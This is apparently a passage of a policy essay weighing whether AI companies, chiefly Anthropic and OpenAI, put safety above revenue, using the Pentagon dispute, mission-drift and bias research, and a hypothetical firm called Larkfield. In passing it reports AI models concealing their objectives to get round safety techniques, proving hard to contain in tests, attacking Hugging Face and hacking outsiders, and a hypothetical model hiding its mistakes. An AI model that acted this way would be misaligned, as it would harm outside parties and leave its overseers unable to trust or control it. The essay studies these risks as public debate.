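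The contract was a small loss, worth about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported that month. By the third quarter, the company was taking in nearly the contract's value every day. The wider consequences were more serious. Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before the listing. Anthropic was suing over these losses, so it had a reason to estimate them high. But its priorities should be judged by what it expected in February, when it couldn't know that a court would block the broader bans or that investors would disregard them.

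The refusal brought benefits too. CNBC reported that Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Many of Anthropic's employees had joined because of its principles, and some might have left if it had given in. A cynical executive could have foreseen these gains, but would have found it hard to be sure they would outweigh losing every military contractor as a customer. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved similar limits. Among the public cases, a company that cared only about money would have been most likely to act differently in this one.

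It is less clear that the refusal made anyone safer, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The replacement argument applies here as it does to training. Anthropic had also already loosened other limits and was defending the two that remained.

The litigation is unfinished. The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked the two broader bans. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds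 Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the panel delayed the effect of its decision.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). If the ruling stands, other suppliers will know that a safety limit in a contract can count as a security risk, and the next refusal will be more expensive.

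### Signs of pressure inside the companies

Shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum, Amodei said in a podcast interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible", and that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold each year. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and was in no danger of closing soon, so "survive" must mean something closer to keeping up with competitors.

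Anthropic's actions in the days after the interview are mixed evidence. On February 24, the day Amodei met with Hegseth, the company's new safety policy took effect without the old promise to pause unilaterally. Keeping that promise might one day have meant losing its place at the frontier. Two days later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon, keeping a different restraint that was costing it money at the time.

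OpenAI's clearest retreat was from a pledge it made in 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than people and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib thought it implausible that the company had simply found the risk to be smaller than it feared, because both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on capabilities if their safety work had become obsolete. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 also takes about 20%, but that is measured against the computing the monitored models use, which is much less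 than the company's whole supply.

Employees now have a lot of money at stake. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the other employees average at most about $17 million. The delay in the earlier example reduced the company's value by 2%, which would cost the average employee roughly $350,000 to $880,000. Employees other than the founders had to keep at least nine-tenths of their shares through the first day of trading. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

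Some employees are speaking against their own financial interests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

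People who stand to lose hundreds of thousands of dollars from a delay are more credible when they call for one. But the sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are less than 0.5% of Anthropic's staff alone, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is. It may be held mostly by the researchers who have seen the models, which would make it more worrying, or by people who were already pessimistic.

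An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and added that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to allow more security work. Both said that safety might slow their companies, but neither told Mills which result would keep a model off the market.

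One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only weaker ones. Companies would lose the revenue from their best products, and the risk might not fall much. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, and a company could use its private models to speed up its own research.

### Other organisations that sell to fund a cause

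Charities and social enterprises faced this tension long before AI companies did. Researchers call it mission drift when an organisation loses sight of its social purpose while trying to earn revenue. In *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair divide such organisations into two types. In an integrated organisation, such as a lender that makes small loans to the poor, the customers are also the people it exists to help. In a differentiated one, the customers and the beneficiaries are separate groups, so managers can neglect the beneficiaries without losing sales. The paper is theoretical. It explains how drift could happen but does not measure how often it does.

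Some of the people who benefit from Anthropic's and OpenAI's work are also customers, such as those who use Claude for medical research, but most of the people whom safety work would protect are not.

Even an integrated organisation can drift from its mission. Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent to poor women, and later became a bank. In 2007 its owners sold 30% of its shares to the public for about $450 million. Richard Rosenberg of CGAP, a research group that promotes financial services for the poor, reviewed the sale and found that borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest and tax. Defenders replied that the profits had let the lender grow from about 60,000 clients in 2000 to more than 600,000 in 2006. Both sides could be right, since the high rates paid for growth that served the mission but also continued long enough to make the owners very rich.

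A single scandal may be unrepresentative. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), by Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, uses eleven years of data on rated lenders in many countries. Its main measure of drift away from poorer borrowers is average loan size, since larger loans usually go to better-off people. Average loan size had not grown across the industry, which suggests that drift is not inevitable. But lenders with higher average profits tended to make larger loans.

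Hospitals offer a closer test of whether mission-led organisations behave differently, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals operate side by side. In 1990 California began to pay extra to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals went after the newly profitable patients just as for-profit ones did, and he concluded that they were no more altruistic. In a 2002 paper, he found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the money where they had more for-profit competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Alphabet, Meta and xAI, so this finding should worry anyone who relies on their missions to restrain them.

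Other evidence favours nonprofits. Jill Horwitz's *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005) examined more than 30 services at American urban hospitals between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as psychiatric emergency care, and nonprofits fell in between. A mission may therefore affect what an organisation is willing to lose money on, even if it pursues new revenue as eagerly as any other. AI companies are harder to judge than hospitals, however, because outsiders can't count the catastrophes a laboratory has avoided the way they can count the services a hospital offers.

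### How a financial stake affects judgement

Drift doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which students all read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer's auditor and others the seller's. The researchers then offered to pay them for accurate private estimates of the company's true value. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors, which suggests they had come to believe the figures that suited their clients.

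The other experiment used 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm. Each judged five ambiguous accounting cases, and half of them imagined that the company they were judging had hired them. Those auditors were about 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules, even though the client was imaginary and they had nothing to gain.

This kind of bias can more easily affect people's judgment when evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about AI safety often is. Anthropic, for example, has run inconclusive tests of its models' biological knowledge. An employee with $17 million in shares may sincerely find such a result reassuring.

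The bias is smaller in people who form a view before they know which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. The students also predicted what a judge would award. When they learned their roles before reading the case, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they read the case first, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. A company can't make its employees forget that they own shares, but before it trains a model, it can decide what result would stop the release. At that point, nobody knows whether the rule will cost the company money.

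Disclosing a conflict of interest may not reduce the bias it causes. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 when their incentive was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. Perhaps they felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Anthropic tells investors that its commercial interests and its mission may conflict, but this disclosure doesn't necessarily make its judgements more reliable.

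The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with shares in Anthropic, most of the participants were students, and a wrong answer couldn't kill anybody. Unlike someone auditing an imaginary company, an AI researcher also has a strong personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The results make it likely that large shareholdings bias safety decisions, but they don't show by how much.

### What a handful of public cases cannot show

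Outsiders learn about restraint mostly when a company announces it. Suppose a company faces 40 decisions in which safety would cost it money, holds back in four and publicises all four. To the public, it would look the same as a company that held back in all 40 but publicised only four.

Many decisions to hold back probably stay private, partly because describing an unreleased model helps a company's rivals. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, which the public learned only later. In November, its spokesperson mentioned the training delay because a journalist had asked about something else. Private decisions to go ahead despite a warning are at least as hard to see, since the company has a strong reason to keep quiet about them and the warning usually turns out to be a false alarm.

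There are also too few cases. If a company put safety first in only 47% of its decisions, four decisions picked at random would still all favor safety about one time in 20. The real cases are far from random, because most followed an incident or an ultimatum that had already drawn attention.

These cases also cannot show whether having a mission makes a difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have one. Testing that requires a comparison with developers that exist to make a profit, and they sometimes hold back too. Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public. CNBC reported that December that Google's executives had explained the caution to staff by saying that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. Google released its chatbot, Bard, a few months later, after ChatGPT's popularity had made the demand clear.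 A profit-led company would be expected to behave this way, but a mission-led company waiting for better safeguards could have made the same announcements on the same dates.

Anthropic has allowed evaluators to be embedded in the company, and they could supply some of the missing evidence. They could count the decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted and publish how many went each way, without describing the models involved. If evaluators at Google or Meta did the same, people could compare companies that have a mission with companies that don't.

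## How can each side argue the point well?

Until embedded evaluators publish such counts, people will keep arguing about individual decisions with whatever evidence a company chooses to release. They can argue better by taking a few questions in a fixed order, because the answer to one often determines which others are worth asking.

### Six questions

Suppose somebody says that an AI company can't afford to delay its next model.

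1. What purpose is the speaker appealing to? It could be the owners' profit, a mission, national security or the needs of customers. The speaker has to name one and keep to it.
2. Is success the purpose itself or a means to it? The speaker owes this answer as well. If the purpose is profit, success is the end, and the conversation can go straight to question 5.
3. How does success become safety? The defender has to describe a route, such as research that next year's revenue will pay for, and say how much of it the delay would block.
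4. What would happen otherwise? The defender has to compare releasing the model now with releasing it later. A critic owes something here too, because extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Amodei recalls that the question for anyone proposing a pause in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?"
5. Who bears the risk? The company owes this answer, because it has the test results. The answer must cover people who own no shares and never buy the product.
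6. What finding would make the company stop? The company has to name one. The critic should be ready to name a finding that would make the release acceptable. Someone who thinks no test could ever justify it is objecting to building AI at all, and should say so.

Anthropic has partly answered question 5 in its own prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. The victims would bear any losses that the insurers and the company couldn't pay for.

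### Who has to prove what?

These questions put most of the burden of proof on the company because it creates the risk, holds most of the evidence and keeps much of the gain, and because the people at risk have not agreed to it.

Developers can make a good case that the burden of proof should fall on the critic instead. In most of life, people may do whatever nobody has shown to be harmful. No developer can prove that a model will never do harm, so a critic who demands that proof has ruled out every model in advance. Delay can also kill people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

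Which side should carry the burden depends on what each mistake would cost. Let D be the benefits the public loses through a delay, H the harm a dangerous model would do, and p the probability that this model is dangerous in a way the delay would fix. Waiting is better if

pH > D, or p > D/H.

In the earlier worked example, D is $30 billion and H is $100 trillion, so the threshold is 0.03%. The company would have to show that the chance of danger is below about 1 in 3,300, and a critic with one serious doubt would probably win. But if the model could do at most $40 billion of damage, the threshold is 75%, and the critic has to show that the model is probably dangerous. A single rule about the burden of proof would therefore be wrong for many models.

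A critic could abuse this formula by imagining an enormous H. Lawyers deal with this problem by distinguishing the burden of producing enough evidence to make a question worth hearing from the burden of persuading the court about the answer. A critic of an AI company could reasonably carry the burden of production by describing a specific route to disaster and giving some evidence for it. The company would then carry the burden of persuasion. This division fits what each side can do, since outsiders can describe a danger but usually can't run the tests that would rule it out.

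In Anthropic's case, the company itself has supplied much of the critics' evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is enough evidence to justify considering the question.

Amodei answers that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and points out that the race to the top depends on this claim. If careful work can't make the risk small, persuading rivals to copy that work won't make it small either. Lifland expects that making the risk that small will take many years. Amodei may be right, but the burden of proof is on him.

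### Confusing the company with the mission

Defenders often argue from a harm to the company to a harm to the mission without explaining why the first would lead to the second. For example, they go from "we would lose the lead" to "AI would go badly".

An argument for a country's lead in AI can easily be mistaken for an argument for a company's lead. In a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic gives its mission as ensuring that humanity gets through the transition to transformative AI "safely and beneficially", then discusses "the imperatives of staying ahead". Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead of China's Communist Party. They could do that with Anthropic in third place, since OpenAI and Google are American too, so the paper doesn't show that Anthropic itself needs to lead.

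A defender can repair the argument by showing how Anthropic's loss of customers could make misuse more likely. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are very strong. He adds that trials produced worrying results and that the company has blocked possible attempts at misuse. A defender could argue that if customers left for a developer with weaker safeguards, more people would be using a model that could help them make a weapon.

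This claim specifies a route, a rival and a harm, so both sides can investigate whether it is true. It may well be wrong, because someone who wants to make a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, however many ordinary customers Anthropic has. Anthropic's market share would then matter only if it led the rival to improve its safeguards.

Defenders can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the more a restraint hurts the company, the more it helps the public. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a training delay. Lifland puts the delay at six weeks, during which other research continued. In his model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

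Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this practice while AI progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This shorter wait could therefore do more for safety than the longer one. The estimates are very uncertain, but they address what the public gains from a delay, which its commercial cost doesn't measure.

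### Does Anthropic tell investors a different story?

Companies with a mission are also accused of answering their critics with the mission and their investors with profit. Anthropic's listing makes it possible to test this, because the company wrote for investors in its October 2026 prospectus and Amodei wrote for the public in September and November.

A difference in tone between the prospectus and the essays would prove little, because a prospectus is a legal document that warns investors how they could lose money. The accusation is serious only if investors who read the prospectus would expect different behavior from the company than citizens who read the essays would.

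The cover of Anthropic's filing discloses the company's mission to investors. It states the company's public benefit and its duty to balance this with the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. But "balance" doesn't rank the three interests, whereas Amodei's September essay says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". A director could balance the interests as the filing describes without putting prudence first.

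Stating a mission in a prospectus doesn't guarantee much. Ortutay notes that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, though the words weren't legally binding. Anthropic's purpose is part of its certificate of incorporation, which is a stronger commitment, but experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

Readers disagree on how candid the filing is about danger. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. They fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages and include a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

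Both descriptions can be accurate, because Nolan compared the filing with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with his own beliefs about AI. The filing's phrase "could pose" is vaguer than what Amodei has said elsewhere. It fits a one-in-a-million risk as well as it fits the 10% to 25% chance that Amodei, according to Nolan, gives to AI destroying humanity.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. That is a fair criticism of what the law requires companies to publish, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic deceived anyone, since a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares.

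The two sets of documents are consistent on pacing. Anthropic unilaterally commits only to embedded evaluators in both the September essay and, as Mowshowitz reads it, the filing, so people who expected more had misread the essay.

The documents are much harder to reconcile on AI that improves itself. Amodei told the public in September that this process could outrun human understanding and control, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Yet the business plan that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus depends on self-improving AI to keep up with rivals. Someone who had read only the essay would be surprised to learn that the company's survival might depend on it.

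Anthropic has a partial defence. In a passage of the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from models helping with routine programming to models building their successors without human involvement. He considers only the far end "dangerous and ill-advised", and the business plan may stop short of it. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that misaligned models could undermine the research they carry out for the company.

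But a company that expects to lose unless it moves along the spectrum has a strong reason to keep shifting its stopping point. Anthropic could answer the accusation by stating the same limit in the same words to investors and the public, and by telling investors how much revenue it would give up to stay within that limit.

### When the speaker stands to gain

Critics make mistakes too, and a common one is to reject an argument because its author profits from it. Amodei would be richer if people accepted his case for staying at the frontier. The earlier experiments on financial bias are a reason to check that case closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

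His shares are a good reason to want another witness when he asks people to take his word for something, such as what job candidates told other companies. They are irrelevant to whether his conclusion follows from premises that anyone can check, such as that a law took three years to pass.

Discounting a chief executive's claim is different from believing the opposite. A critic might think there is a 40% chance that a delay would help a reckless rival, and then hear an executive say that it would. If the executive would have said so whether or not it was true, the critic has learned nothing and should still think the chance is 40%. Lowering it to 5% would treat the statement as evidence that a delay wouldn't help the rival.

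A speaker with an interest can also mislead people by leaving things out, even if every statement is true and every inference is sound. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Checking him closely therefore means looking for missing evidence as well as errors, and outside evaluators can do that only if they choose what to examine.

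Critics have interests too. Some work for rivals or invest in companies that sell safety products, and others have reputations that depend on the danger being real. The same standard should apply to them.

Another mistake is to treat revenue as proof of bad faith. A company would seek a lot of money whether it wanted money for its own sake or sincerely believed its mission required it. Four of the nine items on Calvin's list against Anthropic have this weakness: three about spending on chips and computing power, and one about Claude leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks. These are good evidence that Anthropic is speeding up, which may be dangerous, but weak evidence about its motives.

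Other items on the list are more informative. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. A company protecting its sales would have had more reason to write that than one that cared mainly about safety. The letter could still have been an honest error, and Amodei has agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

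Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei's position without discussing his motives. He had written that powerful AI might be one or two years away, and had asked for transparency rules first and binding rules later. But California passed its transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. If his forecast was right, his plan was too slow. He could answer by changing either the forecast or the plan, and he has since asked for binding rules.

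A vivid comparison can also contain a useful argument. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50, when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

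A defender can reply that a slower car needs less distance to brake, so slowing down helps if the driver will see the edge at all. In Häggström's analogy, the fog is too thick for the driver to see it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether tests will reveal a dangerous capability in time for the company to stop. Both could look for evidence about this, which would be more useful than arguing about whether Amodei is sincere.

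Critics are also wrong to assume that delay does no harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI eventually prevents 10 million deaths a year, and a two-month delay postpones that benefit by two months, about 1.7 million more people would die. That is roughly the expected number of deaths from a 0.02% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save lives overall only if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.02 percentage points.

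A critic may well be able to argue for a larger reduction. The delay would also probably cause fewer than 1.7 million deaths, because other companies would continue and researchers could keep using existing models. But a critic who leaves these deaths out of the argument has no answer for a patient who might die because of the delay.

### Being right and being in charge

Karpf's reply to Amodei's September essay combines two objections that people should keep separate, one about whether the plan is any good and the other about who should make it.

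Karpf calls all three steps of the plan "potentially good ideas". But he objects that they favour Anthropic, that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way, and that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation, even if its proposals are good.

A defender who shows that embedded evaluators would be useful hasn't answered Karpf's point. Karpf, in turn, would be wrong to treat the benefit to Anthropic as evidence against evaluators. A rule can help the company that proposed it and still protect the public, just as kitchen inspections help careful restaurants as well as diners.

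Karpf also uses the listing as evidence of Amodei's priorities, writing that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who thought money would make AI safer would also want to go public, and greater worry might make them want to do it sooner. The evidence would be stronger if Amodei had believed waiting would make AI safer and had gone ahead anyway.

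Karpf and Amodei are closer than they appear on who should decide. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules and hold companies liable, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive. In his essay, Amodei also wants society to "have a say". By November he was proposing that the government be able to block both the training and the release of a model, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. That would probably set back the leading company most, so it is harder to argue that his proposals all favour Anthropic.

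Lifland expects "many huge problems" if the government has the power to block models, but he supports giving it that power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. This distrust is also the best reason to take Karpf's objection seriously, because a burden of proof does little if the company that must meet it also decides whether it has.

Karpf says nobody can read the essay neutrally, because readers who think Amodei is one of the good guys will find it responsible, while those who think he is a huckster will find more hucksterism. The six questions partly avoid this problem, since readers can ask for a route to safety or a stopping point without first judging his character.

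### One exchange, two companies

Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a model. Its testers have found that the model sometimes hides its mistakes, and they want three months to find out why. A critic asks the chief executive to wait.

In the first version, Larkfield exists to make a profit for its shareholders. The chief executive's reply that waiting would cost them $3 billion is therefore relevant. The critic can't accuse Larkfield of betraying its purpose, so the critic asks instead why people who own no shares should accept the risk.

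The chief executive says that the release is legal and that setting limits is the government's job. The critic replies that Larkfield spent last year lobbying against the law that would have set them. If that is true, the chief executive can no longer use the law as a defense, and would do better to offer something that outsiders want, such as insurance or an independent test.

Suppose the chief executive now says that a careless rival, Brackley, would win the customers and make the world more dangerous. This changes the stated purpose from profit to public safety. The critic can ask whether Larkfield would also give up $3 billion when doing so made the public safer. If it wouldn't, public safety isn't the reason for the release. The claim about Brackley could still be true, though, and the critic would still have to answer it.

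The second version differs only in that Larkfield's charter says it exists to make AI safe for humanity. Citing the $3 billion is no longer enough. The critic asks what the mission would lose from the delay, and the chief executive explains that a tenth of revenue pays for safety research, so the delay would cut research funding by $300 million. The critic replies that Larkfield could pay for the research from the $20 billion it has in the bank. The legal defense also fails, because the charter requires the company to do more than obey the law.

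Pointing to Brackley is now a proper answer, since it concerns the purpose Larkfield claims to have. The critic asks how many customers could leave within three months. The chief executive produces contracts showing that a third of them could, and a survey in which most of that third say they would choose Brackley. Brackley runs no tests for concealment.

The critic could propose a smaller delay, in which Larkfield releases the model only to the customers who might leave, and only for tasks where people check the results. This would be a better reply than saying that Larkfield is rich and that its staff own shares, because neither fact addresses the survey results. If the chief executive refuses the smaller delay too, the critic can ask what the testers would have to find before Larkfield withdrew the model.
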